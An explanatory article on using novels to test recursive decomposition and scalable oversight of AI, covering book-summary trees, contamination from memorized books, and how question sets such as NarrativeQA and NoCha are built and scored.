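# Full-Length Books as Tests of Recursive Decomposition: Questions, Summaries and How They Are Scored

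## Why a novel can stand in for work that people cannot check

Recursive decomposition is a way of doing a task that is too large for one person or one AI model. Someone splits the task into smaller tasks, splits those again where they are still too large, and combines the answers step by step into an answer to the original task. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) applied this method to whole novels. A model summarized each passage of a book, then summarized groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary remained. The work was mainly a way to study how people can supervise AI systems whose output is too long or too difficult for them to check.

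Training or evaluating an AI system requires a signal that separates good output from bad. In a video game, the score is that signal. For a summary of a news article, a person can read the article and two candidate summaries in a few minutes and say which is better. A summary of an entire sub-field of scientific research, an example that Wu and colleagues give, is harder to judge because a person would first have to know the sub-field, and training takes a great many judgments. One could score something easier, such as how often the summary's words relate to the topic, but the system would then learn to raise that score, and the summaries might not improve. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people judge or train AI systems on work too long or too hard for them to check directly.

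For books, the decomposition is a summary tree. With a twelve-chapter novel, for example, a model summarizes each chapter, then summarizes the chapter summaries in three groups of four, and finally summarizes the three results. Each summarizing task is a node. Leaf nodes work on the original text, and the root node produces the summary of the whole book.

| Node | Input | Number | Height | Depth |
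|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | One chapter of the novel | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Middle node | Four chapter summaries | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Root | Three group summaries | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Height counts levels up from the leaves, and depth counts levels down from the root. In a tree as regular as this one, either number determines the other, but this isn't true when branches differ in length. For example, if the novel also had an epilogue whose summary went straight to the root, the epilogue's leaf would have height 0 and depth 1.

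OpenAI's tree for *Romeo and Juliet* has the same three levels. According to Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, a short commentary on the project, the model condensed the play's 25,433 words into 72 leaf summaries totaling 5,809 words, then into 7 summaries totaling 692 words, and finally into one summary of 116 words. It wrote the final summary from those 7 summaries, without the play's text in its input.

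### Two proposals from 2018

The book experiment builds on two earlier proposals about supervision. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, set out iterated amplification, a method for training models on tasks "beyond human scale", which no single person can perform or evaluate. A human expert H breaks a question into subquestions, passes each to a copy of the current model X, and composes an answer from the results. The expert and the copies form a composite system, Amplify^H(X), and X learns to produce the composite's answers on its own. The expert then has better assistants, so the composite can answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. X answers at random at first, so the expert does all the real work, but later the expert mostly coordinates.

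The scheme only needs the composite to do slightly better than one copy of X alone. If ten copies together did 10% better than one, X would still have something to learn from them.

Christiano and colleagues had already described questions about a hundred-page design document that the expert never sees in full. The expert looks at small parts as needed and, they hope, can keep dividing the question until each piece depends on isolated facts. They tested only five toy problems, with a hand-written program in place of the human expert. One problem concerned a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and asked where a given item ends up after many shuffles. To find its place after 16 shuffles, the program splits the question into where the item is after 8 and where 8 more shuffles take it from there. Across the five problems, the model learned from between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposing program,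 whereas ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But two correct half-answers to the shuffling problem always make a correct whole, which is not true of answers about two halves of a novel. Christiano and colleagues accepted that these experiments could not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

The second proposal, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), uses an AI system that writes fantasy novels as its example. In reward modeling, a model learns from human feedback to score outputs, and a second system trains to earn high scores. In the recursive version, a system that people have already trained helps them judge the next, more capable one. To give the novel-writing system feedback on their own, users would have to read each novel from beginning to end. An assistant could instead outline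 the plot, trace how the characters develop, check the grammar and comment on the prose, and each of these jobs is simpler than writing the book. The jobs have to cover every aspect of the novel, because the writing system may take an unassessed aspect in any direction.

Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce it. This assumption is weaker for book summaries. Wu and colleagues paid labelers to write and judge summaries, and the labelers needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and a little over an hour more to summarize it. A judge who has to read the book first therefore saves almost no time compared with someone who writes a summary. Judging becomes quick only if someone or something else has done the reading, which makes books a fair test of assisted evaluation. Leike and colleagues also left open whether one assistant's mistakes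 grow into larger mistakes in the next system, or whether training can dampen them.

Wu and colleagues describe their method as a form of iterated amplification in which the way of dividing the task is fixed and training starts at the leaves of the task tree. They also describe it as a form of recursive reward modeling, if the lower-level summaries are seen as helping a person judge the higher-level ones.

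### The stand-in argument

Experimenting on novels is a way to study tasks that a supervisor cannot check as a whole. The book experiment imposed this limit by showing each labeler only the input to one node and the summary produced from it. The labeler judged the summary against that input. For the root of the *Romeo and Juliet* tree, this meant reading about 800 words instead of more than 25,000. Labelers could have read entire books, but that would have cost more than fifty times as much as reading for a single node.

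The next premise is that someone who reads the whole book can still check the result. Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a website where people rate books, and had two labelers read each one, summarize it, and rate the models' summaries. Such readers' judgments serve as ground truth, the standard taken as correct. Many of the tasks that motivate the research have no practical equivalent. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. One could wait to see how each design turns out, but every data point would take ten years.

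Judging a summary takes less work for labelers who see only the input to a node than for people who read the whole book, and researchers can compare the two judgments. If the labelers approve of summaries that the readers reject, the less laborious supervision has failed, and the comparison gives some idea of how badly. Wu and colleagues found a gap of this kind, which could not have been seen from the node ratings alone. Whole-book summaries were rated significantly lower than the work at any individual type of node, and they attributed this to errors that accumulate on the way up the tree. Readers of the book gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries a 6 out of 7 and just over 15% a 5, but on average its summaries remained well below those that people wrote. The comparison between levels is rough, because a 5 for a summary of one passage need not mean the same thing as a 5 for a summary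 of a novel.

If supervision that takes little human effort reliably agrees with people who know the whole book, it becomes a candidate for tasks where nobody knows the whole. Failure on novels is stronger evidence than success. Novels are written for ordinary people to follow, so a method that misjudges them probably has little to offer for harder material, while one that judges them well may still fail on it.

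### What fiction offers, and where the analogy is weak

A novel contains most of what a judge needs to assess a summary of it, so any careful reader can do the judging and the experimenters do not have to find specialists. Novels are also plentiful and varied. The 40 books from 2020 included fantasy, horror, romance, historical fiction, mysteries and science fiction.

The important facts in a novel are also spread out, which should make decomposition harder. In a mystery, the importance of a detail from an early chapter may become clear only near the end. Wu and colleagues mention love or resentment that builds through small signs, each too minor to include in a chapter summary, though together they form a major theme of the book. They chose narrative fiction because they believed it was the hardest kind of book to summarize, and their results give this some support. Six of the 40 test books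 were nonfiction, and all six were among the eleven whose model summaries received the highest average ratings. Six books is a small sample, and Wu and colleagues do not call this strong evidence.

A novel, however, is long but not conceptually difficult. When Leike and colleagues list reasons why people cannot evaluate an outcome, they name technical material such as machine code, complex objects such as a folded protein, and delayed effects such as those of a new gene in an ecosystem. In such cases, a small piece may be as hard to judge as the whole. Nearly any literate adult can judge a page of a novel, so every leaf of a summary tree has a competent supervisor. The book experiment assumes this and tests only what happens above the leaves.

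A book's text also comes in order, so a simple program can divide it into sensible consecutive passages. Wu and colleagues distinguish two operations in recursive decomposition, choosing the subtasks and responding once those subtasks have been answered, and they trained their model only on the second. In most other work, choosing the subtasks is a large part of the difficulty. Wu and colleagues give the example of a research report on ways to deal with climate change, where somebody has to think of asking how nations avoid ruining a resource they share. Cutting a text into passages would not produce that question. A good result on novels therefore doesn't show whether a person or a model could divide up a task that can't be split this way.

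The test also differs from the real case because researchers can rely on the readers who make it possible. Wu and colleagues used ratings of whole-book summaries to choose the sampling temperature of their baseline models, which controls how random the choice of words is. Ratings of single passages favored the same settings, but the researchers could know that only because they had collected both kinds of rating. Someone supervising work that nobody can check has to make every such choice without ratings of the finished work.

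### Was it oversight research?

*Summarizing books with human feedback*, OpenAI's announcement of the 2021 experiment, describes the book summaries as a test of alignment techniques that could scale to tasks people struggle to evaluate. One commenter in an online discussion of the paper, however, found it more interesting as capabilities research, which makes AI systems better at things, than as alignment research, which aims to make them do what people intend. The commenter had assumed that the usual incentives to build better systems motivated the work.

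The argument for that description is that the human effort the method needs grows slowly, if at all, as books get longer. A longer book adds nodes to the tree, but each node is still a short summarizing task, and a model that has learned the task from a sample of nodes can do the rest. If each level of the tree needs its own examples, the human data grows with the number of levels, but a book ten times as long needs just one more level when every node combines ten summaries. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that models trained only on the opening part of each tree, the first node at height 1 and the leaves below it, did about as well on whole books as models trained on entire trees. This may be partly because training on entire trees went worse than they had hoped, for reasons they could not fully explain.

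A member of the team replied to the commenter that the project was mainly a first experiment in recursive oversight, and conceded that the team should probably have gone straight to richer decompositions. Suppose a character from the first chapter reappears in the second, but the summary of the first chapter left her out. In a fixed tree, the model has to guess who she is. A better procedure would let it send a question to a model that had been given the first chapter. The problem extends beyond summaries. If decomposition stays crude, then past a certain scale supervisors will have to judge an AI system's plan by running it and seeing whether it scores well, because the plan will be too large for anyone to evaluate beforehand. The commenter partly agreed, but thought the real supervision problem was more like summarizing *Alice in Wonderland* after someone had torn out the pages and put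 them back at random.

The other concession was that getting a model with a small input to process a whole book is more a capabilities problem than an alignment problem. The GPT-3 models that Wu and colleagues used took in 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 words, while the books in their training set averaged over 100,000 words. The model needed the tree as much as the labelers did, so it is hard to separate what the experiment shows about supervision from its use as a workaround for the small input.

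Many current models can take a whole novel in one input, so experimenters no longer have to split up a book because of its length. The test now depends on experimenters deliberately limiting either how much of the book the model doing the work may see or how much the judge may read.

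## Choosing books the model does not already know

Limiting how much of a book a model may see works only if the model did not learn the book in training. Suppose a summary tree loses the murderer's name before the final summary, and a model must then name the murderer from that summary. If the novel is *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, the model will probably answer correctly anyway, because the web is full of accounts of the plot. This raises the score even though the decomposition lost the information. Such prior knowledge, whether of the book, summaries of it or the test's answers, is called contamination. It can affect the model that writes the summaries, the model that answers questions from them and any model used as a judge.

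### What GPT-3 knew without reading

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues tested their summaries on NarrativeQA, a set of questions that people wrote from Wikipedia plot summaries of books and film scripts. UnifiedQA, a model with 3 billion parameters, read the tree's summaries and answered the questions. The researchers also gave the questions to GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, without any summary or source text. GPT-3 beat the best published results on every metric except ROUGE-L, where it came extremely close. On BLEU-1, which measures how many words of an answer also occur in a reference answer, GPT-3 scored higher than both the best earlier system (35.3) and UnifiedQA with the tree's summaries (about 22).

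GPT-3's lead over the tree may come partly from its size and from the sample answers in its prompt, which it could imitate. But it could only get the facts from its training or by guessing. Wu and colleagues ran UnifiedQA with empty summaries and used the result as a lower bound.

That comparison covers only the model that answered the questions. The summaries came from a fine-tuned GPT-3, which also drew on what it had learned in training. In one trial, the researchers renamed many characters in a Harry Potter book, including Voldemort. The text still called him "you-know-who" in places, and the summarizer changed this back to "Voldemort". A labeler who read *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes*, a prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy, found characters in the summary who appear in the trilogy but not in the prequel. In other summaries, the model put a real actor's name in place of a fictional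 one.

The prequel was one of the 40 books from 2020 that Wu and colleagues chose because GPT-3 could not have been trained on them. The list also includes *Ready Player Two*, a sequel, and *Midnight Sun*, which retells *Twilight* from another character's point of view, so GPT-3 could have learned much of the plot in training. Prior knowledge may also partly explain the high ratings for the six nonfiction books. One of them is Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, and GPT-3's training data covered his presidency at length. Fiction may also be harder to summarize than nonfiction.

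### Which novels models remember

In 2023, it was still unclear which books OpenAI's models had memorized, because the company did not publish its training data. To find out, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, drew 100 short passages from each of 571 works of fiction. Each passage contained one character's name and no other names. They removed the name and asked GPT-4 to supply it. The passages give almost no help in guessing the name. One of the researchers tried the task and got nothing right, and always answering "Mary", the most common name, would be right 0.6% of the time.

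GPT-4 supplied the correct name for 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% from the first Harry Potter book and 62% from *Pride and Prejudice*. Its average was 24% for novels published before 1923 and almost the same for science fiction and fantasy, but only 3% for bestsellers and 2% for English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain.

Public-domain classics dominate the top of the list. Anyone may copy them, so complete texts, quotations and study guides accumulate online. For books published before 1928, GPT-4's accuracy rose with the number of search results Google returned for phrases from the book (a rank correlation of 0.74, against 0.37 for later books). Chang and colleagues suspected that a book's popularity explains both the accuracy and the number of results. They also found that GPT-4's wrong names were more likely to come from books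 it had memorized than from books it had not. Knowledge of famous novels can therefore cause mistakes about unfamiliar ones, as it did with the *Hunger Games* prequel.

Later work measured memory of the text itself. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book in small steps, gave the model 50 tokens at a time and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as memorized if that probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would still produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005).

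By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely, but less than 2% of most of the 200 books. An average over the training data would hide this difference, so experimenters have to check each novel they plan to use. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered nearly all of a few famous books from commercial models, but 10% or less of the book in most of their experiments. *OWL* (2025), a study of how well models recall novels across languages, also reports high recall for *Alice in Wonderland* and *Of Mice and Men* and almost none for less famous ones.

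These measurements cover exact wording, names and titles, but the main threat to a book test is knowledge of the plot. A model that cannot reproduce one sentence of a novel may still have learned from reviews who dies in it. A low score is therefore only weak evidence that a book is safe to use, although a high one is good evidence that it is unsuitable.

### Newly published books

Most researchers who want unfamiliar books have bought recent ones, as Wu and colleagues did. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), a study of coherence in book summaries, used 100 books published within the previous year. The public alternative was BookSum, which combines famous Project Gutenberg books with reference summaries from study-guide websites. GPT-4 completed several of these summaries when the researchers gave it the opening words, so it had memorized some of the reference summaries as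 well as the books. The researchers also searched online for summaries of their own 100 books and found only reviews that avoided spoilers. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a study of whether statements in book summaries are true, used 26 books from 2023 and 2024.

Cooper and colleagues' results support this remedy, at least for exact wording. They tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended in July 2024, and found no memorized text except copyright notices and popular quotations. But a publication date doesn't prove that a text is new. E. L. James posted *Fifty Shades of Grey* on a fan fiction site around 2009, before a commercial publisher released it in 2012. The training data of BERT, a language model from 2018, included an early version. In the *Speak, Memory* test, BERT filled in 13% of the missing names from the book and almost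 none from the other novels.

New books also become less suitable as test material over time. GPT-3's training data could not have included the novels of 2020, but the training data of a 2026 model may include those books and six years of discussion of them. It may even include the experiment's own output, since Wu and colleagues put their human and model summaries of all 40 books online. Kim and colleagues also released their summaries and annotations, which mark the statements that readers found to be false. These releases let other researchers check the work, but they could also add the answers to later models' training data.

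Because of copyright, neither *BooookScore* nor *FABLES* could include the text of its books in its public release, so anyone who wants to repeat the experiments has to buy them. The *BooookScore* researchers would have advised others to collect fresh books even if they could have legally shared theirs. But if everyone follows this advice, results from different years become hard to compare. If a 2026 model does better on books from 2026 than a 2023 model did on books from 2023, either the model has improved or the books were easier. Running the older model on the newer books would help show which, if it is still available.

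The novels that researchers can share freely are often the ones that models know best. Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) built *SagaScale*, a set of questions on 103 English and Chinese novels, from both public-domain and copyrighted books, but released only the public-domain texts. In *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025), a model receives a novel and a passage of criticism with a quotation from the novel missing, and has to find the quotation. The researchers worried that quotations from public-domain novels are so common in training data that a model could supply them without the novel.

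An obscure old novel might be a reasonable compromise, because it is free to share and a model is less likely to have memorized it than *Alice*. But few people will have read it, so experimenters would have to pay readers, and the full text has probably been on the web for years. Kim and colleagues note that famous books have the reverse problem, since many people have already read them but models have also been trained on them.

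### Renamed characters and unpublished stories

Renaming the characters takes little effort and can be done with any book. But as the Voldemort example shows, a model may still recognize the story from a distinctive phrase, a place or the order of events. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), a study of MMLU, a widely used exam of academic questions, distinguishes memory of exact wording from knowledge spread more widely through a model. Rewording a question can counter the first, but only new material can expose the second. A novel with renamed characters is not new material, so a model may still draw on this second kind of knowledge.

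Renaming is more useful for detecting contamination. If the replacement was complete and an original name still appears in the summary, the model must have supplied it from memory. A summary with no original names may still be contaminated, because the model could have used its knowledge of the plot and copied the new names.

Unpublished or commissioned stories come closest to removing the problem, because no model has seen the text or any discussion of it. The experimenters can also agree with the author on what they may release. But a whole novel is expensive, since it takes a writer months and must be good enough to resemble the books that the test is meant to represent. Short stories cost less, but a story of a few thousand words needs only a few leaves, so it hardly tests the upper levels of a tree. Once the experimenters release a commissioned novel, later models may train on it, as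 with any other new book. They could keep it private, but then outsiders could not check the test.

### Running the test without the book

In a closed-book run, a model answers the same questions without the book or any summary of it. This takes little compute and works on both old and new books. Experimenters can use the results to remove questions or as a baseline.

The rule for removing questions makes a large difference to how many are left. Du and colleagues gave all their questions to four models without the novels and dropped every question that any of them answered correctly. They had generated 11,584 questions with the help of Wikipedia and its Chinese counterpart Baidu Baike, and kept 1,124, with this filter accounting for most of the loss. The highest closed-book score afterwards was 11.7%, which is low partly because the four models used for filtering were also among those tested.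 *RECON* (2026), which tests memory in AI agents using case files rather than novels, has a milder rule. Three models could decline to answer when they were not confident, and the researchers removed a question only if at least two of them answered it correctly. This removed 190 of 1,604 questions, or 11.8%. The milder rule is less likely to discard a question because of one lucky guess, but it keeps questions that only one of the models knows.

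Filtering has a particular disadvantage for summaries. Models are most likely to know the main events of a well-known novel, so the filter removes questions about those events. The remaining questions tend to be about smaller details, which a good summary may rightly leave out.

Using the run without the document as a baseline avoids having to discard any questions. In *MGAL* (2026), a set of tests on long documents, 12 models averaged 73% accuracy with the document and 31% without it. Models could answer some questions from common sense or general knowledge of policy, so the 31% does not reflect memory of the documents alone. Kim and colleagues ran a similar control on models acting as judges. Without any text from the book, the judges did extremely badly at separating true statements from false ones, which suggests that they could not rely on memory of these recent books.

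In an example with invented figures, a model answers 100 questions about a novel and gets 40 right without the book. With the tree's summaries, it gets 55 of the same questions right. The 15-point difference could arise in several ways, and the table gives two of them.

| Without the book | With the summaries | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40 | 25 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | 15 |
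| Wrong | Right | 15 | 30 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 45 | 30 |

In Case A, the summaries correct 15 of the model's wrong answers and spoil none of its right ones. In Case B, they correct 30 and spoil 15, perhaps because errors in the summaries override what the model remembers. Of the 60 questions that the model could not answer alone, it answers 25% in Case A and 50% in Case B. The totals are the same in both cases, so experimenters need to compare the runs with and without summaries question by question.

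Access to the summaries improved the score on these questions in both cases. If the questions were an independent sample, the 95% range for the improvement would be roughly 8 to 22 points in Case A and 2 to 28 points in Case B. The true uncertainty is larger because questions about the same novel are not independent.

The difference does not measure how much information the tree preserved. In Case A, the model could already answer 40 of the questions from memory, so the summaries might contain all of those answers or none of them. Some of the 15 new answers may also come from memory, because a few character names in a summary can be enough for a model to recognize the novel and recall something the summary omits.

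The closed-book run also tests only the answering model. If the summarizer added a fact from memory, the answering model can find it in the summary, and the tree gets credit for a fact that was not passed up from the book's text. Detecting this requires tracing the fact down through the tree to a passage in the book. Tracing it only to a leaf summary is not enough, because the summarizer can add facts from memory there too.

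## Writing questions about a book and marking the answers

Whoever writes questions about a book and decides which answers are correct would normally have to read the book first, which is expensive for hundreds of books. Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) avoided this expense when they made NarrativeQA, the set of questions that Wu and colleagues used. As they describe in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, they had people write questions from plot summaries, and models then had to answer them from the whole story.

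### NarrativeQA, step by step

The researchers took books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly out-of-copyright texts, and film scripts from various websites. They matched each text by title to a plot summary on Wikipedia. Titles can mislead when a book has been made into a film or a film has sequels, so annotators checked that each text and its summary described the same work. The total is 1,567 stories in the paper's text but 1,572 in its tables. *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques* (2021), a later study of the same data, also counts 1,572, made up of 783 books and 789 scripts.

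Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then wrote ten questions with answers from each summary they received, without ever seeing the story. Their instructions were to imagine that they were testing students who had read the story but not the summary. They had to use their own words, and the website blocked copying. Other workers read the summary, judged whether it contained an answer to each question, and wrote a second answer if it did. They judged only 2.3% of the questions unanswerable.

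This produced 46,765 questions, about 30 per story. The stories average about 60,000 tokens, the summaries about 650 and the answers fewer than five. In a sample of 300 questions, 31% asked about a person, 25% asked for a description and 9% asked for a reason.

One question about the film *Jacob's Ladder* asks which injury leads to Jacob's death, and the answer is a bayonet wound to the gut. The stabbing comes early in the script, but the scene in which a doctor gives him up for dead comes at the end, so a reader has to connect the two. Another question asks how Oscar is related to Dana in *Ghostbusters II*. A reader of the Wikipedia summary learns directly that he is her son, but in the script passage the researchers chose as evidence, a man compliments Dana on her good-looking kid, and the reader has to infer the relationship.

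### What a plot summary leaves out

Writing from summaries made the work affordable, since each worker read about a ninetieth as much text. It also discouraged questions tied to one sentence of the story, because the workers didn't have the story in front of them. About 44% of the answers appear word for word in the summary, but only 30% do in the story. Kočiský and colleagues also examined the questions about three films and found that few merely paraphrased a sentence in the script.

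A 2017 model that answered by selecting a stretch of text scored 36 out of 100 when it worked from summaries and 6 when it worked from stories. The scores are on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of their wording two answers share. The gap is weaker evidence about the questions than it looks, because the model couldn't process a whole story. A search program first selected passages for it and may have selected the wrong ones.

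The disadvantage is that the questions can only cover what Wikipedia's editors chose to mention. This is less of a problem for testing summaries than for testing reading in general, because two good summaries of a novel should contain most of the same events. But if Wikipedia leaves out a character's motive, no question will test for it. The questions also inherit any mistakes in the Wikipedia summary. If it names the wrong killer, the answer key will too, and a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong.

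There is also no measured score for people who have read the full story. The paper gives a human ROUGE-L score of 57 for both summaries and stories, but this comes from scoring one of the two answers to each question against the other, and the people who wrote those answers had read only the summary. The score therefore measures how similarly two people word an answer. It isn't directly comparable with the models' scores, because each model's answer was scored against two reference answers and each human answer against only one.

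Some published NarrativeQA scores come from models that were given only summaries of the stories. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, tested them this way and sampled one question per story.

### The wrong book

When a text and its summary describe different works, the questions paired with that text cannot be answered from it. *L-Eval* (2023), a collection of tests on long documents, reports NarrativeQA questions whose main character never appears in the text. For *LiteraryQA* (2025), Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli checked all 177 books in NarrativeQA's test set by hand and found that 8 (4.5%) did not match their summaries. These 8 account for 320 of the 5,350 test questions about books, or 6%. A model that relies on the text it receives will fail nearly all of these questions, but one that remembers the right book from training may answer them correctly,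 so the error favors contaminated models.

Bonomo and colleagues removed those 8 books, along with 20 plays and 11 non-narrative texts, which left 138 books and 4,223 questions. They then had Claude 3.5 Haiku compare every question and answer with the summary and rewrite those it found faulty. One question about *Zuleika Dobson*, a novel set in Oxford, was how Zuleika chooses to leave the city. Its two reference answers were "On a train" and "All of the undergraduate students."

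The model changed 1,608 items, or 38%. The true error rate is lower, because many of the changes only reworded acceptable text. When two of the researchers checked a sample, about 95% of the changes were right if the model had changed only the question or only the answers, but 65% if it had changed both. They removed all 308 items in which it had changed both, and after deleting duplicates they had 3,785 questions.

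Claude never saw the books during this process, so it could make a question agree with the summary but could not correct the summary. The cleaned set also does not mark where in a book each answer occurs, so *LitSeg* (2026), a study of ways to divide literary texts into passages, needed a second set of questions. The missing locations also matter for a summary tree, because an experimenter who wants to know where the tree lost a fact must first find the leaf that should have contained it.

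### When a correct answer scores near zero

NarrativeQA's answers are free text, so correct answers can differ in wording. ROUGE-L compares an answer with a reference answer by finding their longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose this series has L words, the answer has m and the reference has n. Precision is L/m, the share of the answer that matches, and recall is L/n, the share of the reference that the answer reproduces. If both have equal weight, the score is their harmonic mean, 2L/(m + n).

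The reference answer for *Jacob's Ladder* is "A bayonete stabbing to his gut", which has six words, one of them misspelled. The table shows how two invented answers score against it.

| Answer | Correct? | Words | Shared series | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gunshot to his head | No | 5 | a, to, his | 6/11 = 0.55 |
| An unseen attacker drives a bayonet into the stomach | Yes | 9 | a | 2/15 = 0.13 |

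The wrong answer scores four times as high as the correct one. Fixing the spelling of "bayonete" would raise the correct answer's score only to 0.27. A second reference answer helps if it uses the same words as the model's answer.

To find out how much this matters in practice, Bonomo and colleagues had seven models answer 500 questions from NarrativeQA and 500 from their cleaned set. The models were given the books, cut short where they were too long. Two of the researchers marked every answer from 1 to 5. The team then ranked the models by these marks and by each automatic method, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

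| Marking method | τ on NarrativeQA | τ on the cleaned questions |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| METEOR | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Prometheus 2, given reference answers | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Prometheus 2, also given the plot summary | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given reference answers | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also given the plot summary | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1, given reference answers | 0.35 | 0.33 |
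| GPT-4.1, also given the plot summary | 0.51 | 0.56 |

METEOR is an overlap measure that also gives credit for synonyms and different forms of the same word. Prometheus 2 is a small model trained specifically to grade text.

ROUGE-L's ranking had almost no relation to the human ranking, partly because the reference answers average about four tokens, so a model that replies in full sentences gets a low score even when it is right. ROUGE-L placed Claude 3.5 Haiku sixth of the seven models, while Prometheus 2 placed it first. Bonomo and colleagues note that in 2019 Anthony Chen and colleagues found moderately good agreement between overlap measures and human judgments. But the models in that study read summaries and could copy words directly from the text, which made their answers resemble the references.

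The judges did better when they had the plot summary, because they could accept a correct answer that was in neither reference. But they treated the summary as the truth about the book, so they could still reject a correct answer that was missing from the summary.

Seven models are too few to say which judge is best. The 95% interval for Prometheus 2's score of 0.69 runs from 0.33 to 0.98, which includes the other two judges' scores. Bonomo and colleagues also write that every judge agreed better with people on the cleaned questions, but in their own figures agreement was slightly lower for GPT-4.1 when it had only the reference answers and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it had the summary.

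Marking a single answer right or wrong may be easier for a judge than ranking models of similar ability. Du and colleagues compared GPT-4o's marks on 100 answers in *SagaScale* with their own and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. The researchers had confirmed that the reference answers to all 100 questions were correct, so the result doesn't show how GPT-4o marks when a reference answer is wrong.

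It is easier to check whether a judge agrees with itself. *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* (2026), a system for answering questions about long stories, had a model judge each answer five times and reported high agreement among the verdicts. This suggests that the judge is consistent, but it may misunderstand an answer the same way each time. Other papers still use overlap scores for NarrativeQA. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026), for example, marks answers with ROUGE-L.

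### Questions about particular passages

Writing the questions from the novel itself avoids the faults of plot summaries. *NovelQA* does this for 89 English novels. The public-domain ones average about 179,000 tokens, against 74,000 for the books in LiteraryQA. Annotators wrote some questions freely and others from templates, and recorded the paragraphs that support each answer. An experimenter could use these paragraphs to find which leaves of a summary tree should contain the answer. But NovelQA keeps both the answers and the paragraphs private so that models cannot be trained on them.

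Questions written from a paragraph also tend to concern details. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) point out in *One Thousand and One Pairs* that even the NovelQA questions that draw on several passages are often simple counts, such as how many times a character jumped off something and ran. That is a reasonable question for a model that reads the whole novel, but a good summary would leave the number out.

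### Paired claims from people who had read the book

Karpinska and colleagues built NoCha from true and false claims instead of questions, so nobody has to mark free text. They recruited 18 people through the freelancing site Upwork and 5 volunteers, who chose novels they had already read. For each event or character, the reader wrote a true claim and a false one that differed as little as possible, with an explanation. A model supplied one of the two claims in about 30% of pairs. The set has 1,001 pairs about 67 books, 63 of them published in 2023 or 2024 and four of them classics.

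One pair concerns *The Tainted Cup*, a fantasy mystery. In the true claim, a character named Nusis cannot work out what type of portal a certain key opens, despite her skills. In the false claim, she can. The key is really a cure for poisoning, so it opens no portal. To understand why the true claim is true, a reader has to connect Nusis's failure with this fact, which the claim does not mention.

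A model judges each claim separately and gets credit for a pair only if it labels both the true and the false claim correctly. Without this rule, a model that always answered "true" would score 50%. Under the rule it scores zero, and random guessing scores 25%. The rule also denies credit for some correct answers that a model reached through bad reasoning. On a pair about the same key, one model rejected the true claim, saying that the key had not been found in a wooden chest. It then labeled the false claim correctly without disputing that the key had been found there.

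Claude 3 Opus labeled 82.2% of true claims and 64.7% of false claims correctly, an average of 73%, but it labeled both claims correctly in only 49.4% of pairs. The totals that Karpinska and colleagues report imply the following breakdown of its 937 pairs.

| | False claim labeled false | False claim labeled true |
|---|---|---|
| True claim labeled true | 463 | 307 |
| True claim labeled false | 143 | 24 |

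In 450 pairs, nearly half, the model gave the same label to both claims even though exactly one was true. Scoring each claim separately would have counted one correct answer from each of these pairs.

To check the labels for six of the books, the researchers hired a second annotator for each book who had also read it. These readers agreed with 148 of 152 labels (97.4%). NoCha therefore has a score for people who know the full text, which NarrativeQA lacks, although it comes from six readers. Two of the researchers also reviewed every pair. For 121 pairs from eight books, annotators recorded how much of the novel a person needs to verify the claims. One or two sentences were enough for 12% of the pairs and a longer passage for 40%, while 48% required evidence from across the book.

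The whole set cost $3,330, including these checks. Readers earned $3 to $5 a pair and wrote six to ten pairs an hour. The researchers did not have to pay for the many hours of reading. Running the commercial models cost about $8,000.

The best model, GPT-4o, got 55.8% of pairs right. On the pairs with recorded evidence, the commercial models averaged 60% when one or two sentences were enough to judge the claims and 42% when the evidence was spread across the book. The models are from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do. But they show that claims easy for people who know a book can still be difficult for a model given the full text.

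A correct pair doesn't prove that a model understood the book. Three of the researchers read the models' explanations for claims about novels they knew. Among the claims each model labeled correctly, 17% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations were wrong, as were 66% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's.

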